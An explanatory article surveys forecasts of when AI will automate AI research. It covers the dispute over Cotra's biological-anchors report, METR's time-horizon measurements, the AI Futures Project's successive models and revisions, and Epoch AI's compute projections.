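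He restated both claims in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), a discussion he started about the foundation's record. His summary of his reply to Cotra began, "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that if she insisted on knowing in which direction her timelines were wrong, they were too long.

One commenter doubted that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in a 2022 tweet he suggested about 2028, although neither was entirely serious. The commenter guessed that Cotra's median for AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy alone would have been about 2056. By that standard, Yudkowsky would have done better if such AI arrived before 2037, which the commenter thought about 55% likely. Cotra's date now looks too late, but that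 doesn't mean Yudkowsky's informal dates are right.

### Karnofsky's rough bound

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, argued that Cotra had estimated when one route to AI, training a very large model, would become affordable, and had not assumed that AI would come from the methods of 2020. Somebody might have taken that route or a cheaper one by that date. On this reading, her date is a soft upper bound, and the discovery of a better method is a reason to expect AI earlier rather than evidence of a flaw in the model.

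Cotra was less definite. She thought the model gave too much probability to the next few years, when a shortage of data or testing could delay AI even if the compute was affordable, and too little to dates as late as 2075, when researchers would probably have found another route. Overall, she treated the result as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky's defence therefore works better for the method than for her median.

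The bound also holds only if the large-model route works at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to brain size would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design, with decades of further work, was a strong contender. So far Karnofsky looks closer to right, since developers have used thousands of times GPT-3's training compute and models have kept improving. But this doesn't cleanly test Yudkowsky's prediction, because developers have also added kinds of training it didn't cover.

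Karnofsky said he would take the 20-watt comparison seriously if there were a way to count only the power that does useful computing, and evidence that AI improves as this power increases. He would also want to see machines show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and succeed at vision and speech as they approached the brain's. He thought computation was a much better candidate for such a measure. He also saw more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware.

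This is a good answer to the charge of absurdity. Whether a resource is worth comparing depends on how closely ability has followed it, and one silly example doesn't settle that for every resource. But the answer doesn't establish how much compute human-level AI needs, which can remain unknown even if ability rises steadily with compute.

Karnofsky also presented the model as one input among several. He wanted it to change the minds of people who assumed AI was far off and could be ignored. He said it gave people who already expected AI soon for other reasons no argument for changing their view. In his earlier article on bounding, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful.

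The two men also disagreed about Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky thought it suspicious that a 2020 report forecast AI for 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit the law closely, and that his own median was forty years away even after using the report. He added that if AI was going to arrive around the middle of the century or sooner, "a few decades" had been a sensible answer for the last few decades. He even thought Moravec's forecast impressive for such a long-range prediction, but he took it to predict AI between 2010 and 2020, earlier than Moravec's own texts support.

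### Compute, labour and new algorithms

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended using compute to forecast AI without comparing it to the brain. He described AI progress as the product of computing power, research labour and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour going into AI and its supporting software had grown by only a few. He thought hardware explained more of the progress on plausible ways of dividing the credit. A forecaster should use all the inputs but study compute most closely because it has changed the most.

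Vanessa Kosoy objected that the amount of labour determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are. A constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean that algorithms contributed little. Shulman agreed that nobody can separate two causes that always rise together from the trend alone. But he pointed to evidence that can separate them, including experiments like those with old and new chess programs, and shocks that affected only hardware, such as the arrival of graphics chips that could run general programs. He thought this evidence showed that hardware contributed more, especially if one also credits it with the software advances it made possible.

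Kosoy then asked whether old algorithms could match new ones with any realistic amount of compute. Could alpha-beta pruning, a classic method of searching through possible moves, play Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo? Could support vector machines, a popular method before deep learning, classify images as well as modern networks trained on the same data? If not, a better algorithm isn't equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute, and "effective compute" stops being meaningful when the algorithms differ too much.

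Mark Xu answered that old and new algorithms perform similarly with little compute, and that new ones mainly widen the range over which extra compute improves performance. This explains how more compute can keep improving performance even though no single algorithm could have used all of it.

Kosoy pointed out that Xu's account doesn't support Cotra's date. If researchers always find good algorithms soon after the hardware allows them, machines should match the brain no later than when they have as much compute. Machines had already passed Moravec's figure, and in 2021 they were within a factor of about ten of Cotra's lifetime anchor, so Xu's account implied that AI was very close. Cotra put most weight on the neural-network anchors, which assume that somebody trains a brain-sized network with 2020 algorithms. Kosoy saw no reason to think those algorithms would work at that scale. If they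 wouldn't, the amount of compute needed to produce transformative AI with them has no clear meaning.

Yudkowsky proposed testing Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress against past results. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, methods from before 2017 should match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, and methods from 2006 should match anything achieved in 2021 with about fifty times as much. He thought both results implausible. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on the first, since older LSTM networks needed up to 29 times a Transformer's compute even in runs far smaller than GPT-2's.

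Those experiments fit Xu's account too, since the gap was smaller at lower compute. But Xu's account is much easier to apply in hindsight. A forecaster using it in 2010 would have had to know when somebody would invent the Transformer and how far it would extend the useful range of compute.

### The 2026 reassessment

Alexander argued in his 2026 review that Cotra's bet on smooth, measurable progress had mostly paid off. AI had improved largely because companies built giant data centres, and researchers could express improvements in technique as a multiple of compute. He had so far seen no shift of the kind he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. He did credit Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates, that either deep learning would pay off quickly, as it did, or researchers would find something better first.

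Alexander had been more tentative in his earlier review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* (2022). He gave Cotra's report some weight, assuming that compute drives progress fairly reliably and that natural and artificial designs for the same job usually differ in efficiency by no more than a few orders of magnitude. The following years supported the first assumption.

That second assumption links the brain to the forecast, and the evidence for it is thin. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter broadly defended Cotra's approach, calling it the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others, but worried about the claim that the gap between nature and human engineering is roughly constant across fields. The main support for that claim was an eight-page document. To believe it more firmly, the commenter wanted a clear rule for choosing what to compare, more examples, and a repeat of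 the exercise for 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap was equally constant then.

One critic of Alexander's 2026 review objected to averaging the anchors. A rough estimate built from five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, usually ends up within a factor of five of the truth because some of the errors cancel, but only if each guess has some connection to reality. The critic compared Cotra's range to an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth that also gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to a visit by generous aliens. The extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister would still doubt the economist. The critic saw the evolution anchor, with its calculation based on nematodes, as a similar warning sign.

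Alexander pointed out in defence that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the median, but this doesn't show that the remaining anchors are any good. Past forecasts haven't provided a test of them either, because the errors that researchers have been able to measure were in growth rates.

Yudkowsky made a related point when Daniel Kokotajlo described getting a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet. If the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, he asked, why not admit that people start with an intuition and then choose parameters to match it? Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

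### Was run-time reasoning a change of paradigm?

From 2024, AI companies released models that work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering, so they use extra compute at run time instead of relying only on a larger training run. Alexander's critic thought this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress had sped up.

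Alexander regarded run-time reasoning as a real break in the trend, but not a new paradigm. It affected something Cotra hadn't measured, and he thought it too small to explain her error. Another defender of Cotra estimated that it had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but argued that further gains would be harder to get because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. That argument depends on the price of running a model, which has been falling several-fold a year for a given level of ability.

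If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the estimated two years of progress is about a hundredfold gain, or two of the roughly twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander thought separated GPT-3 from transformative AI. A single jump of that size moves the date by two years, while Cotra's median is about twenty years later than many current forecasts.

Yudkowsky set a lower standard than Alexander, one that researchers could meet without abandoning deep learning. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. He said that even a change this small would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it more than halved costs every two years. He didn't expect the technique to succeed, but developers now use it widely. Run-time reasoning also meets his standard if the defender's estimate is right.

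But a change can meet that standard without making progress unmeasurable. Researchers can still count mixture-of-experts and run-time reasoning as efficiency gains, and so fit them into a model like Cotra's. They can't assume, though, that the rate of those gains will stay the same. New ways of using compute may partly explain why MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress is so much higher than the usual estimate of threefold a year.

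### What the record supports

Yudkowsky's first premise, that brains and machines use computation differently, has held up well. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute, current language models take less compute to run than a human brain, but far more to train than a brain uses in a lifetime. A forecaster would therefore have expected such models too early by comparing running speeds, or underestimated the compute needed to train them by using the brain's lifetime total.

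The next premise, that matching the brain in one resource is a poor guide to when AI will arrive, also fits the evidence. Supercomputers passed both the low and high ends of Bostrom's range for the brain's computing power, and human-level AI didn't follow either time. This is strong evidence against dating AI by the first brain-equivalent supercomputer. It is weaker evidence against Moravec, who tied AI to cheap hardware and expected a long period of development.

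His premise about unknown methods applies much better to the early forecasts than to Cotra's. In 1988 and 1998, nobody had found a way to turn large amounts of compute into general ability. By 2020, GPT-3 had shown that training larger Transformers on more text was a promising way to do it, and developers have kept scaling since. Cotra could therefore start from a candidate method, though she still had to guess how far developers would need to scale it.

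None of this shows that compute is a poor input. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano argued that critics of a forecasting method should compare it with the alternatives available at the time, and that brain-based forecasts had done fairly well by that test. One later comparison favours Cotra. In 2020 she expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. According to a commenter in the 2025 discussion, superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 only $300 million. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total. Cotra did better here because she studied what developers could afford and were likely to spend, which she could have done without estimating the brain's compute.

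## What do today's compute-based timeline models keep from the old method?

Like the old forecasts, today's timeline models project a growing quantity forward until it reaches a threshold. Most now extrapolate what AI can do instead of how fast computers run, which is an improvement, but forecasters still mostly guess the threshold. The main models in use in late 2026 give dates from 2027 to about 2032 for the automation of AI research, and some critics expect full automation much later.

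### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and b describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more reliably. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, and the AI may finish much sooner.

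In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

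In March 2025, METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell to 131 days, a little over four months.

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to choose a target. Suppose it is 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year. The formula is the one Bostrom and Moravec used for hardware:

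log2(2,000 ÷ 27) = 6.2 doublings

At 3.6 months each, these doublings take about 22 months, until September 2028; at seven months each, they take about 43 months, until mid-2030.

The doubling time could also keep changing. In the first three results columns of the next table, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

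| Target, in human working time | 10% faster each time | Constant | 10% slower each time | Constant at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 9 months | 9 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months | 43 months |
| A hundred years | 27 months | 46 months | 87 months | 90 months |

Whether the trend bends hardly affects the wait for a horizon of one month, but it changes the wait for a horizon of a hundred years by five years. In the accelerating case, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI can do any task a person can, however long.

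The measurements are also getting less precise, because the best models now succeed at nearly all of METR's older tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. An error of that size moves a forecast date by only about a month, far less than the choice of target does.

### The AI Futures Project's model

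The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind that scenario.

The model has three main milestones. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that the company would rather rely on alone for research than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which is a higher standard than human-level AI.

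Like Cotra's model, this one extrapolates effective compute, which it converts into ability with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

capability index = a + b × log(effective compute)

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests. The forecasters set a and b so that the line matches the best model's score of 161 points in August 2026 and the current growth of 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds the same number of points. They also said that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability seems "increasingly fraught".

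The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reduced the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Nobody had measured either figure. By August, the project considered relying on time horizons a huge weakness of the method, because it was unclear which horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an automated coder.

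The other weakness they named was the disagreement over how much the time-horizon trend would accelerate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows that changing the one parameter that controls the acceleration could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler alternative has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

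### Coding speed-up as a replacement

In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters added two other ways of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the capability index. The other, which they gave the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies work.

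Its simple version assumes that the excess over normal speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift of an automated coder | Date |
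|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | spring 2030 |

The threshold is a guess here too, but raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the forecast by only about four months. The present uplift matters more, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR thought those results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Surveys at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in the spring of 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is an average. Staff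 may also overestimate the help they get.

Faster coding also speeds up research by less than it first appears. In July 2026, METR (2026) worked through the case of researchers who produce eight times as much code as before. If coding takes a share β of their time and nothing else gets faster, a standard economic formula gives

research speed-up = 8^β

With β at one half, the result is 2.8.

The full model also includes AI's effect on its own development and changes in how fast compute and staff grow. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted Kokotajlo's results for the uplift method, which gave a median date of October 2027 for the automated coder, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. The time-horizon and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the parameters of all three, though he said he had not worked out the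 results beforehand.

Another reader objected that no speed-up of human programmers, however large, shows that AI can work without them, because a speed-up only multiplies the work humans do. The project team replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing everything. This is plausible if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones. If they are the hardest to hand over, such as deciding what to build, the speed-up could grow for a long time without AI being able to work alone.

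### The November 2026 revision

The forecasts changed sharply three months later because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that the capability score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about test difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

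METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They stressed that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast means far more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive.

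The next table gives the dates that Lifland and colleagues obtained for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate research taste, the skill of choosing and judging experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much research speeds up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
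| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Taking everything into account, all the authors expected this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

These results are less independent than they look in the table, since most rely on recent figures from Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. To get the full model's February date, the forecasters ran it many times with different parameters and kept the few runs that matched. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because its structure is wrong, the runs they kept may also predict poorly. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

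Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can fully check the main input. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI's work is closest to the old method, since much of it projects compute itself. Its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether electricity, chips, data or delays within the hardware would stop training runs from growing. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 200 times GPT-6 Astra's roughly 10^27 operations in 2026, which implies growth of 3.8-fold a year, close to the recent rate.

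This projection doesn't include a compute threshold for human-level AI, so it doesn't give a date for when human-level AI will arrive. Its compute estimates could be right regardless of what AI turns out to be able to do. A forecaster who wants a date has to assume how much compute is enough.

GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, calculates how much companies would invest in compute as AI takes over more tasks. It also calculates how much compute each task needs, and for this it still relies partly on Carlsmith's brain estimate. Users can change the settings and get very different dates, so GATE is more useful for comparing assumptions than as a single forecast.

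| Model | Where the threshold comes from | What turns compute into ability | Growth rate that matters most | How close the measure is to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extrapolation | a guess, such as one working year | nothing: the trend follows the calendar | doubling time of the horizon | close for checkable software tasks |
| AI Futures, August 2026 | mostly a guess about coding uplift | an index that rises with the logarithm of effective compute | growth of coding uplift | close for coding |
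| AI Futures, November 2026 | estimates of the best human researchers' skill and of what automation requires | the same index | AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic | close for AI research, not for other work |
| Epoch AI's 2030 projection | no threshold | nothing | training compute | distant |
| GATE | estimates of compute per task, partly from the brain | an assumed share of tasks automated at each level of effective compute | investment and algorithmic progress | an economic outcome, through assumptions |

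None of these models has a measured threshold for automating research, because nobody has yet built an AI that can do it. Moravec at least had a brain to study, but he measured computers in operations per second, which indicated little about intellectual ability. The time-horizon and uplift models use much better measures, because a program that completes a day of software work has shown an ability that matters for automating research.

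### Would a year-long horizon mean automated research?

The brain forecasts failed because reaching the compute threshold did not bring the ability it was supposed to indicate. A forecast based on a 2,000-hour task horizon could fail in the same way. An AI with that horizon would complete half of the year-long tasks in a set like METR's, but to replace researchers it would also have to choose the tasks, notice when a project is going wrong and judge results that nobody can check automatically.

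METR's November tests show a gap of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so progress on them may only be delayed.

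Forecasters can expect very long time horizons and still doubt that automation is close. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, posted earlier in 2026, the author expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of the year on software tasks that are easy to check. The author also put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. If both judgements are reasonable, a year-long horizon on such tasks can't be the threshold for full automation.

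Transformer's *Against the METR graph* questions whether METR's tasks are realistic enough to support conclusions about replacing workers. Figures from inside AI companies suggest how much results on real work could differ. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon for that work is therefore around two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

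Naam (2026) made a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. Estimates based on the trend in the original *AI 2027* scenario were over 100 times both.

How much this delays a forecast depends on whether the gap stays constant. If practical horizons are always 33 times shorter than METR's, they reach any target five doublings later. At 3.6 months per doubling, that adds 18 months and moves the 2,000-hour date from September 2028 to about April 2030. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If he is right, the delay has no fixed length. Practical ability is still improving, though, since OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks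 doubled in seven months.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Extrapolating time horizons assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, and one driver was rapidly growing compute. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examined this dependence on compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve because researchers have more compute for experiments. Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

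They then applied this to OpenAI's projections of its own compute. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implied. Their model excludes the possibility that AI improves algorithms fast enough to sustain progress without more compute, which is what the AI Futures forecasters expect. Seven years is therefore close to the longest delay to expect if AI does start to automate research.

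The same rule gives a smaller delay for the 2,000-hour example. Suppose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year until the end of 2027 and 1.9-fold a year afterwards. The slower rate is half the earlier one on a logarithmic scale and matches Cotra's old assumption. At the end of 2027 the horizon is about 350 hours. The remaining two and a half doublings take 7.2 months each, which moves the date from September 2028 to the middle of 2029. If the target is a hundred years of work, the same slowdown delays the date by nearly three years, because much more of the growth comes after 2027.

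A slowdown affects late dates more than early ones. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained why this is true of its own distribution. It projects that compute and human labour will grow more slowly further into the future, so a delay spreads the probability over many more years.

Progress could also slow before growth in total compute does, because of how companies divide that compute. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024, and suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. But it predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had started as a tiny share of training, so companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. Raising it from 1% to 50% of the total, for example, is a 50-fold increase that a company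 can make only once. METR's November figures still showed horizons growing about tenfold a year, so this slowdown hadn't arrived.

### How the forecasts have changed

The AI Futures forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. The table lists Kokotajlo's estimates up to August 2026 and the group's November estimates. The milestones differ, so rows can't always be compared directly.

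| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | median 2028, most likely year 2027 |
| December 2025 | automated coder | median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | median mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | full automation of AI research | median end of 2028 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |

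The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and the July estimate from an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The new model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, the authors moved their dates earlier because AI seemed to be speeding up research more than they had thought. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but swings this large within a year show that the evidence only weakly constrains the date.

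Specific predictions about 2025 are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. By August 2026, the group estimated that progress so far had run at 70% to 90% of that pace. At the original 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Those dates don't account for slower growth in compute and staff.

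The measures behind the average differ widely. Second Thoughts pointed out that by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centres were much closer to schedule. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the prediction and later passed it. In early 2026, progress was furthest behind the scenario on the measure most relevant to AI automating its own development. By November, METR's estimate put that measure ahead of schedule. AI research may have accelerated that much within a few months, but at least one of the two estimates could also be badly off.

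Forecasts of METR's horizon have been reasonably accurate so far. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median, although the harder set of tasks makes the comparison inexact. METR staff did about as well in an informal poll, giving on average a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and a 29% chance of passing 32 hours.

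These successes support extrapolating METR's trend a year ahead, but they don't test whether a particular horizon or uplift would bring automated research. Similarly, Bostrom's accurate hardware dates didn't test whether 10^14 or 10^17 operations per second would be enough for a mind.

### The case for later dates

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, then came to doubt what forecasters were inferring from them. METR's study concerns AI research. People with long and short timelines disagree most about a separate question, whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field. An AI researcher can run experiments on a computer, but learning to do other jobs may require data that somebody has to collect in the world. The study gives people who already believed in that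 bottleneck no reason to change their minds.

Tadepalli also thinks compute for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but final training runs are a small part of what AI companies spend on research. If more experiments explain the faster progress, AI's contribution is smaller than METR guessed, and the acceleration will fade when companies can no longer expand their compute as quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the same study as showing no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this while so much of METR's evidence remains secret.

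Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a considerably longer wait. Erdil gave 2040 as a median for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures forecasters give 35% to 65% for AI of roughly that standard arriving a year earlier. Both sides think such AI could arrive within a few years, and both know that models already complete software tasks lasting a day or more. They disagree mainly about how much else has to happen before AI can do everything people do, and extrapolating time horizons can't answer that.
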